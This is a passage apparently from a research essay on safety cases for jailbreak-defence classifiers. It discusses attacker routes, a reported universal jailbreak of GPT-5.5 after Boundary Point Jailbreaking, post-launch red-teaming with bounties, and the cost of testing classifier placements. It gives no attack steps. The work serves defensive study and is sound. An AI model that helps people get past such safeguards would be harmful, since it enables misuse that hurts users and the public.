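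However, attacker effort is hard to optimise. An attacker takes the easiest route, so closing one of two equally easy routes adds almost nothing. With R deployed, P closes c and Q closes f, but attackers still have an easy route unless the developer adds both. Returns therefore don't diminish, and the greedy rule can fail as it does for worst-class recall. Capping each class at a target, as SATURATE does, would help only if the developer knew how much effort each class required under every placement.

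The effort needed to jailbreak a system can also fall suddenly. CNAS reports that over 1,700 hours of testing on Anthropic's January 2026 system produced no universal jailbreak (one that works on many different requests). In April, after the invention of Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These are different systems, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the new method alone. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, everyone else can use it with little effort.

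Clymer and colleagues therefore propose keeping the red team working after launch, offering rewards for jailbreaks, and requiring the developer to fix a dangerous weakness within a month. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level after a universal jailbreak appeared. They acknowledge that a month is too long if an attacker can do serious harm within days. They also warn that a representative set of requests is hard to write when there are many routes to harm, so this approach also relies on an incomplete list.

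The safety case sets a limit on risk but doesn't include the number of benign users flagged. A developer could use the covering program to find several placements that flag few benign users, then have a red team attack each one. Testing all 1,048,576 placements of 20 classifiers would be impractical. Testing ten for 1,700 hours each would take 17,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for nine people.
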